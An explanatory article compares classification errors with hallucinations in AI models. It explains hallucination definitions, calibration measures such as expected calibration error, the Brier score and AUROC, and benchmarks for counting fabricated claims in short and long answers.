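# Hallucination and classification accuracy: two notions of error in AI models

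## Choosing an answer and producing one

Hallucination and classification error are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) model can be wrong. A classification error is a wrong choice from a fixed list, such as when a mail filter sends an invoice to the spam folder or a program that reads skin photographs marks a harmless mole as cancer. A hallucination is content the model made up, such as a court case that never took place, complete with parties and a year. The two arise differently, and a model can make few errors of one kind and many of the other, though people often describe both with a single percentage.

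A classifier is any system that assigns an input to one of a given set of labels, and researchers call such a task discriminative. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual modern design for text. A neural network turns the text into a list of numbers, a final layer turns that list into one score per label, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A spam filter might end with 0.93 for "spam" and 0.07 for "not spam", and it outputs the label with the higher number. Even if the network makes a mistake, the output is still one of the two labels chosen in advance. A classifier with *k* labels can be wrong about any one input in exactly *k* − 1 ways.

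A generative model produces something new (text, a speech transcript, an image) by sampling from a probability distribution that it learned from examples. A language model does this in small steps. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write out for a response of any length. For a prompt *x* and a response of three tokens it is

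p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Suppose the prompt asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. The model might give "March" a probability of 0.09 and, after "March", give "7" a probability of 0.04. "March 7" then has a probability of 0.0036, about 1 in 280. If the model samples that date, it looks to the reader just like a date with a probability of 0.99. The generation loop doesn't check the date against a register of births unless a developer has attached a search tool that does so.

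### One birthday in four formats

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese language model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, as the correct date is in autumn. A newer model may well get this birthday right, but the same fact can show how much depends on the form of the question.

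A true/false question might be whether Kalai's birthday is 3 July, and a random guess would be right half the time. A multiple-choice question might offer the three dates above and the correct one, so a random guess would be right one time in four. An open question about his birthday has 365 possible answers (leaving out 29 February), of which Kalai and colleagues count 364 as wrong. The last format is a request for a short biography of Kalai, with no question about his birthday.

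| Format | What the model outputs | Wrong answers available | Success by blind guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True/false | One of two words | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four options | A letter from A to D | 3 | 1/4 |
| Open question | A date | 364 | 1/365 |
| Line in a biography | Any sentence, or none about the birthday | No fixed number | No fixed value |

Luck is only part of the difference. Suppose a model has picked up from its training text that Kalai's birthday falls in autumn, and nothing more. It can correctly answer "false" to 3 July. It can also get the multiple-choice item right every time, because the season rules out all three wrong dates. On the open question it still has about 91 autumn dates to choose from, so a specific answer will be wrong about 99% of the time. The information is identical in all three cases. (An examiner could make the multiple-choice item harder by putting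 all four dates in autumn, which would push the model back to one in four. A score on a choice format depends on the wrong options as well as on the model.)

When writing the biography, the model also decides which claims to make. It can leave out the birthday, write "in autumn", or write "September 30". It can make three safe statements or thirty risky ones. Models readily add detail. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a title along with a university and a year, which the question had not requested. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT, and the years were 2002, 2005 and 2007. None of the titles or years was right.

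In *Factuality of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort existing tests of factual knowledge into these same four formats: yes/no questions, A-to-D questions, short answers (including lists), and long free text such as biographies. They describe long free text as a realistic case and perhaps the most demanding of the four. It has no answer key, so a grader has to break the text into single claims and look each one up. Many test designers avoid this work by restricting the model to one of the shorter formats, so their tests measure something closer to choosing an answer than to producing one.

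In any of the formats, a system might also abstain, meaning that it gives no specific answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". An ordinary classifier has no such output, so its designer has to add one, usually by withholding the label when the top probability falls below some threshold. A language model can already output "I don't know", because it is a string of tokens with a probability like any other. The DeepSeek prompt practically invited this response, but the model didn't give it in any of three attempts. Abstention doesn't work as a blanket policy because, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but answers nothing.

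### An older meaning of "generative"

Statisticians were contrasting "generative" and "discriminative" models long before chatbots existed, and they meant something different by it. The standard reference is Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. As the title suggests, both kinds of model in that paper are classifiers. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, or else learns a direct rule from inputs to labels. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y), that is, how inputs and labels occur together, and then works back to the label with Bayes' rule:

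p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

A spam filter can use either a generative or a discriminative method. Naive Bayes, the generative method that Ng and Jordan studied, counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. To classify a new message, it multiplies together the probabilities of the message's words in spam, multiplies the result by how common spam is, does the same for ordinary mail, and picks the label with the larger product. It is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another once the label is fixed. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the message, and picks the label from the sign of the total, without modeling what spam looks like.

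Ng and Jordan found in 2001 that naive Bayes, a generative method, can be more accurate than logistic regression, a discriminative one, when training examples are scarce, but can fall behind when they are plentiful. Given unlimited training data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But with *n* input features, it may need on the order of *n* training examples to get near its best performance, whereas naive Bayes can, under fairly mild conditions, get near its own (worse) best with on the order of log *n*. This qualified the prevailing view that discriminative methods were almost always better, which Vladimir Vapnik had supported by arguing that one should solve a classification problem directly rather than solve a more general problem first.

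Both methods output a label rather than an email, and the paper scores both by how often the label is wrong. "Generative" in this older sense describes how a system arrives at a label, and a generative classifier that outputs only labels cannot fabricate anything. But a system that has learned p(x | y) can also sample a new *x*, which connects it to modern generative models. Naive Bayes used this way would produce spam-like words in no particular order. A large language model has learned a far richer distribution over text, so its samples read as prose, with names and dates in them.

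It also means that one language model can do both jobs. Kasa and colleagues describe classifying text with a model that generates it token by token. During training, the label goes in front of each text. To classify a new text, the software tries each candidate label in front of it and picks the one that makes the text most probable according to the model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the same idea, but replaces the usual start-of-text token with a special token for each class. The label can also go at the end, where the model predicts it as the next token. This is faster because it takes one pass through the network however many labels there are.

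Kasa and colleagues compared such methods with conventional discriminative classifiers on nine text datasets, training every model from scratch. The discriminative classifiers did better among the smallest networks once there was enough data. When the networks were largest (12 layers) and labelled examples were few, token-by-token models did better. This matches the 2001 finding, but the pattern appeared only in sufficiently large networks.

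A chatbot needs no special training to act as a classifier. Terven and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-14B write a short answer to a factual question, then gave the same model the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They read off the scores it gave to the tokens "True" and "False", without having it write a reply, and converted the difference *z* between them into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model used the same weights to produce an answer in the first step and to choose one in the second. A claim that a language model is "90% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model was producing answers or choosing them.

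Kalai and colleagues argue that producing an answer is in a sense harder than judging whether one is valid. A model that generates only valid statements has implicitly judged the validity of every statement it might have made, while a classifier only has to judge the statement it is given.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover most research, is plausible content, stated as fact, that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was meant to use. (The word comes from psychology and fits badly, since no perception is involved. Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that it encourages people to think of the software as human.) False content and unsupported content overlap a great deal but are not the same, and researchers disagree about which the word should mean.

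The disagreement goes back to work on automatic summaries, where there was always a source document to check against. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, and distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, a BBC article said that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan, and a summary called Khan the "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, as when another summary of the same article changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel.

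By this definition, a hallucination can be true. One system's summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. It is less clear how often this happens. Maynez and colleagues' human annotators judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample to be erroneous. But Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much hallucinated content agrees with world knowledge and can even improve a summary by supplying background.

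Chatbots made hallucination harder to define, because most questions to a chatbot come with no document to check the answer against. The standard had to be something else, either the real world or the training data. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, added the real world as a standard. They divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the response's own logic. Under this scheme, any false statement about the world can count as a hallucination, whatever its origin. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) even lists "outdatedness hallucination", a statement that was once accurate and no longer is.

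*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argues that factuality and hallucination are distinct problems because they have different standards of comparison. Factuality is judged against the world, which requires some authority outside the model, and people may dispute that authority. Hallucination is judged against what the model had access to. The paper therefore redefines an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one as output inconsistent with the training data.

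Most of Bang and colleagues' examples are about the Summer Olympics. In late 2024, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Games were in Tokyo. That is wrong, because Paris had since hosted them, but the training data support it, so Bang and colleagues count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the source the user told the model to follow. An answer that the latest Games were in Cape Town is both false and a hallucination, because the Games have never been there.

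A learned misconception works like the Tokyo answer. If thousands of web pages repeat that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that learned from those pages may repeat it too. This false claim is a hallucination under the broad definition, but not for Bang and colleagues, who exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. The choice of definition affects how people read results from tests such as TruthfulQA, a well-known set of 817 questions built around popular false beliefs. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists it under "factual hallucinations", whereas Bang and colleagues complain that people mistake it for a hallucination test. They seem to be right about this, since a model that has stopped repeating popular myths may still make up a stranger's birthday, about which there is no popular belief to repeat.

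Others make the same distinction, with some variation. Wang and colleagues say it is crucial to distinguish factual errors from hallucinations, and note that accurate content can still be a hallucination if it is off-topic or more detailed than the request. Bang and colleagues also cite the 2024 journal version of the paper by Augenstein's group as distinguishing the two. In the 2023 preprint, Augenstein and colleagues use "hallucinations" more loosely, for false or misleading output in general, and only later divide them into failures of faithfulness to the input and failures of factual correctness.

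The best argument for keeping the two apart is that they have different remedies. Abstaining stops the model from making up a birthday but doesn't give it the correct one. Giving the model a current encyclopedia to consult fixes the Tokyo answer. Abstention would prevent that error only if something in the model signalled that its information was out of date. The best argument against keeping them apart is that it is hard to do in practice, because hardly anybody outside the companies that train these models can search the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in, along with questions about things that do not exist. A user who gets a wrong answer is also no better off for learning that the training data contained it.

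The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination have changed, which can confuse anyone who reads older and newer papers together. Maynez and colleagues classed the year 2016, added to a summary from outside the document, as an extrinsic hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues, who follow the *HalluLens* scheme, count anything that the supplied context does not support as intrinsic, so the same addition would be intrinsic under their usage. Contradiction of the source is the one case that both usages call intrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article which says that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary which says that the regulator rejected it.

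Some theorists drop truth from the definition. In a framework that Adam Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala proposed in 2024, a fact is whatever belongs to the collection of documents that the training data come from. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia does not contain. A true sentence about an obscure village would count as a hallucination if it wasn't in Wikipedia. This is an odd use of the word, but it makes the problem precise enough to prove theorems about.

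Kalai and colleagues show why the competing definitions often agree in practice. If the training data contain no errors, every false statement is also unsupported by them. (An unsupported statement can still be true, as in the village example.) Real training data do contain errors, which matters a lot for popular misconceptions but much less for the birthday of a little-known person. Unless some page in the training data happened to print the same wrong date, a false answer such as 15 June is also unsupported, and is therefore a hallucination under both definitions.

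## How a classifier's errors are measured

Suppose a program labels each of 1,000 claims true or false, and 50 of the claims are false. It labels 90% of each kind correctly, so it labels 45 of the 50 false claims as false, but also 95 of the 950 true ones. Statisticians call a table of these outcomes a confusion matrix.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
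| False claim | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claim | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker's accuracy is the share of all claims it labels correctly, (45 + 855) / 1,000, or 90%. Its recall is the share of false claims it catches, 45 out of 50, which is also 90%. Its precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, 45 out of 140, or 32%, so about two in three flagged claims are true despite the checker's 90% accuracy.

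A program that passed every claim without reading it would be right about all 950 true claims, so its accuracy would be 95%, five points higher than the real checker's, but its recall would be zero. Accuracy counts all mistakes alike, and with nineteen true claims for every false one, it mostly measures how a program handles the true ones. The real checker's usefulness depends on the job. An editor who rereads the 140 flagged claims and prints the other 860 unread lets 5 false claims through instead of 50. A program that deleted everything flagged would remove 95 true statements to get rid of 45 false ones.

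Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are false to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a checker flags 90% of false claims (r = 0.9) and 10% of true ones (f = 0.1). If 5% of claims are false (b = 0.05), its precision is 0.045 / 0.14, or 32%. If half were false, its precision would be 90%, and if one in a hundred were false, 8%. Its accuracy would be 90% in all three cases. Precision measured on a test set with many errors therefore doesn't apply to ordinary text, and test sets often contain many errors by design. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 1,000 truthful and 1,000 hallucinated answers from the HaluEval collection.

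Many checkers give each claim a score and flag the claim when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Agnimo and colleagues, who tested whether measures of a model's uncertainty can identify its hallucinated responses, note that giving every response the same score produces an area under this curve equal to the share of errors in the data. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than a constant score when half the claims in the test set are false, but it is ten times what a constant score would get on the 1,000 claims above.

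### Confidence

One can also read a score as the probability of being right. For an ordinary classifier, the score is the probability it gives its chosen label. With a chatbot, researchers either read the probabilities of the answer letters from the network or ask the model to write a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to write a number. Its prompt requests a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess.

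Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. No finite test can check this exactly, because few answers share precisely the same confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

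Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, and 51 of them (85%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 65% confidence, and 28 of them (70%) are right. On a plot of accuracy against confidence, the first group lies 10 points below the diagonal and the second lies 5 points above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

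ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *nₘ* is the number in bin *m*, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. With ten bins of equal width, the example gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If there were only two, split at 50%, all 100 answers would fall in the upper one. Its average confidence is 83% and its accuracy is 79%, so the ECE would drop to 0.04 without any change in the model, because overconfident and underconfident answers would partly cancel out. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, so many papers also report mean confidence minus accuracy (+4 points here). Guo and colleagues also give the largest gap in any single bin, for uses where the worst case matters.

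The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, take the stated probability *pᵢ*, subtract 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all answers:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and the example scores 0.1675. Statisticians like the Brier score because it is a "proper" scoring rule, one on which a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true belief. To see why, take a group of answers that all have confidence *q* and of which a share *a* is right. Their average score works out to

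(q − a)² + a·(1 − a)

The first term is zero only when *q* equals *a*, so reporting a *q* above or below *a* makes the score worse. The second term doesn't depend on *q*. It is large when the group contains a mixture of right and wrong answers, and small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Terven and colleagues warn that a better Brier score alone does not show better calibration, because it can also come from separating right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

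AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random confidences would score about 0.5. The example has 79 × 21 = 1,659 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 612 of them and ties in 795, so the AUROC is (612 + 397.5) / 1,659, or about 0.61. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would be the same.

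### Accurate and calibrated are different things

Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states a confidence of 25% is perfectly calibrated, because the guesses are right a quarter of the time, but their accuracy is very poor. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always states 99% confidence is far more accurate, but overconfident by 9 percentage points. Examples that are both accurate and well calibrated, or neither, are just as easy to construct.

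| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser, always states 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| Guesser, always states 99% | 25% | 0.74 | 0.735 | 0.5 |
| Good classifier, always states 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Good classifier, always states 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| The 100-question example | 79% | 0.08 | 0.168 | 0.61 |

The overconfident classifier has a better Brier score (0.098) than the perfectly calibrated guesser (0.188) because it is right much more often. In the table, only the 100-question example has confidence figures that would help someone decide which answers to double-check, since each of the first four rows gives all its answers the same confidence.

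Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can therefore bring its ECE down to almost nothing by attaching that average to every answer. This complicates comparisons between methods of estimating confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best ECE in some of its comparisons, because methods that give answers nearly the same score reach an ECE near zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC reveals this failure, but it can miss large differences in calibration. In one set of the paper's results, the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fairly close AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.70, but their ECEs were 0.31 and 0.06.

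### Overconfident networks, 2017 to 2023

Neural networks were once considered well calibrated, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that they were on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

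Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss is the average of −log(p), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In theory, this loss is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones. But a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence in them. On new photographs, this extra confidence is unjustified. In one run, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its calibration got worse. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they did not claim to have proved the cause.

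They recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by a single number *T*, chosen on held-out examples, before the softmax step. If a spam filter's scores are 4 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam", softmax gives 98% for spam. With *T* = 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and softmax gives 88%. The top label stays the same, so the accuracy cannot change, but the ECE can fall a great deal. A network can also be accurate without being overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer designs for image models, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

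OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known calibration plots for a language model. OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the answers A to D on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the answers in each bin were correct. All four answers to a question counted, so good calibration required answers with a probability of 10% to be correct about one time in ten. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, was highly calibrated. Its calibration was significantly worse after post-training, the stage that turned it into an assistant and included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

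Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots and point out that A, B, C and D are the only plausible responses in them. Their own theory uses distribution calibration, which compares the probability a model gives to a group of texts with how often that group occurs in the training distribution. The base model's good result fits the theory of the loss described above. Another probable reason for it is that a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity than the ResNet to become overconfident about examples it has already learned.

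OpenAI's plots covered one model and did not separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects on MMLU, using six models whose base and post-trained versions are public. They ran each post-trained model twice, once in the chat format and once with the plain prompt used for the base model. With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. Alibaba's Qwen3 (4B) went from 67.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.04 as a base model to 73.0% and 0.24 as a chatbot. All six models showed the same pattern, so the GPT-4 result was not peculiar to that model, and most of the rise in ECE comes from post-training.

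### Measurements from 2026

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 new four-option questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They scored a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

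| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The volunteer had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), lower even than the most accurate model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost equally accurate, yet one had twice the calibration error of the other. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the random guesser's 0.1875, though all five were right more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worst by a wide margin. Its confidence levels clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and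 its confident answers were often wrong.

Other tests turn up similar pairs. On multiple-choice questions about Finnish patient records, two versions of Meta's Llama, 3.1 and 3.3, scored 95.7% and 95.0%. Their ECEs were 0.123 and 0.039, according to *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has two neighboring entries at 46.50% and 46.44% accuracy, with calibration errors of 20% and 51%. (Scale Labs squares the gaps before averaging them, so these figures are not directly comparable with ECE, and only 24% of the exam is multiple choice.)

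A model's calibration also depends on how hard the test is. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same "hard–easy effect" in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

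Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, the model guesses their age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, scored 53.0% overall, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53.8%, and the best possible guesses would score 56.8%. But Haiku's average confidence was 79.8%, compared with 53.4% for Gemini.

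Newer models can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In a small medical test described in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 got every forced-choice question right. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by about 21 points, and its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to rank against the right ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and to state its chance of success on each. It resolved about one in ten, a remarkable result for open research problems, but its average stated chance was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by stating 10% every time.

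Measured calibration also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 (70B) had an ECE of 0.03 when they read its confidence from the probability of the word "true", 0.17 when it wrote a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". They also found that post-trained models were, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an identical answer when it appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. A calibration figure may therefore not hold if the model, the questions or the way of asking changes.

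### What the measures take for granted

These measurements are simplest when the answer options are fixed. The guesser's Brier score of 0.1875 is a baseline only because there are four options, and OpenAI could plot GPT-4's probabilities because there were four letters to look up. An open question about a birthday has no fixed list of answers. "March 7", "7 March" and "03-07" are different strings with separate probabilities, and a model's confidence in the date is spread over all of them. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured calibration only on multiple-choice questions for a similar reason, and called long-form text an open area of research. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) still treats ordinary ECE as inapplicable to free-form answers and uses a variant designed for open-ended text.

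The measures also need someone to supply one right label for each item. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that in July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse judged that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's makers partially replicated the finding and have continued to revise the questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer at 95% confidence looks both mistaken and overconfident. Sometimes more than one label is defensible. For example, one summary included the election year 2016, which the source article never mentioned. The year is correct if the label means "true" but an error if it means "supported by the source".

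Finally, someone other than the model chooses the questions. When Michael and colleagues used HaluEval, the models only stated how likely each answer they were given was to be correct, and the researchers had fixed the share of false answers at about half. The checker at the start of this section received 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. When a model writes a biography, nobody sets the number of claims or the number of false ones in advance.

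## How fabricated content is measured

To count fabrications in free text, a researcher first has to choose a unit, which can be a question, a single claim, a whole answer or a citation. The same output can give very different percentages depending on the unit. The researcher also has to choose a denominator. Many papers call the result a "hallucination rate" whichever unit and denominator they use.

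### Short factual questions

The simplest tests ask for one short fact, such as a date or a name, without offering multiple-choice options. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, OpenAI's SimpleQA. A grader compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question has one accepted answer, so the grader does not have to break the response into separate claims.

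We can calculate at least three error rates from these marks. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 questions right, get 30 wrong and abstain on the other 30.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Questions the model attempted | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| Questions it did not get right | 30 / 60 | 50% |

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues divide by the attempted questions and call the result a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides by the questions the model did not get right and uses the same name. The same behavior would therefore score 43% on one test and 50% on the other. (When researchers ask about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist, they count how often the model describes the thing anyway.)

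### Claims and whole answers

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for checking long answers claim by claim. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements, each with one piece of information) and checked every statement against Wikipedia. "Born in Leeds in 1950, she trained as a chemist" would give three statements, one each for her birthplace, birth year and training. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58%.

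The 42% can include true statements that Wikipedia omits, so it isn't the share of the model's statements that were false. The average also gives every biography equal weight, whether it has five statements or fifty, and excludes refusals. On the basic score, a model that wrote only "She was a chemist" about each chemist could get 100%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this last problem in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. Their test, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each asking for a long answer. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, replacing "she" with a name, for example. It then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, runs Google searches on the rest and decides whether the results support them. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not, the score combines two quantities:

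precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims that a reader would want, which the researchers set in advance. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). With *K* = 64, an answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.27. An answer with 60 supported and 15 unsupported claims scores 0.86. This is a sensible way to reward informative answers, but it can't also measure fabrication, since the answer with 15 unsupported claims scored about three times as high as the one with none.

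Someone who wants to use a long answer as it stands may care more about whether it contains any false claim at all. If each of *n* claims has the same probability *ε* of being false, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false claim) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 1% claim error rate and 100 claims, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. A further calculation shows that about 37% of such answers would contain exactly one false claim and 26% would contain two or more. The share of flawed answers depends heavily on their length:

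| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 35 claims | 100 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 83% | 99% |

Claims in the same answer often depend on one another. Once a language model has written a wrong birth year, it may also give the wrong ages at graduation and death. Min and colleagues found more unsupported statements in biographies of rarely mentioned people, and more toward the end of a biography than at the start.

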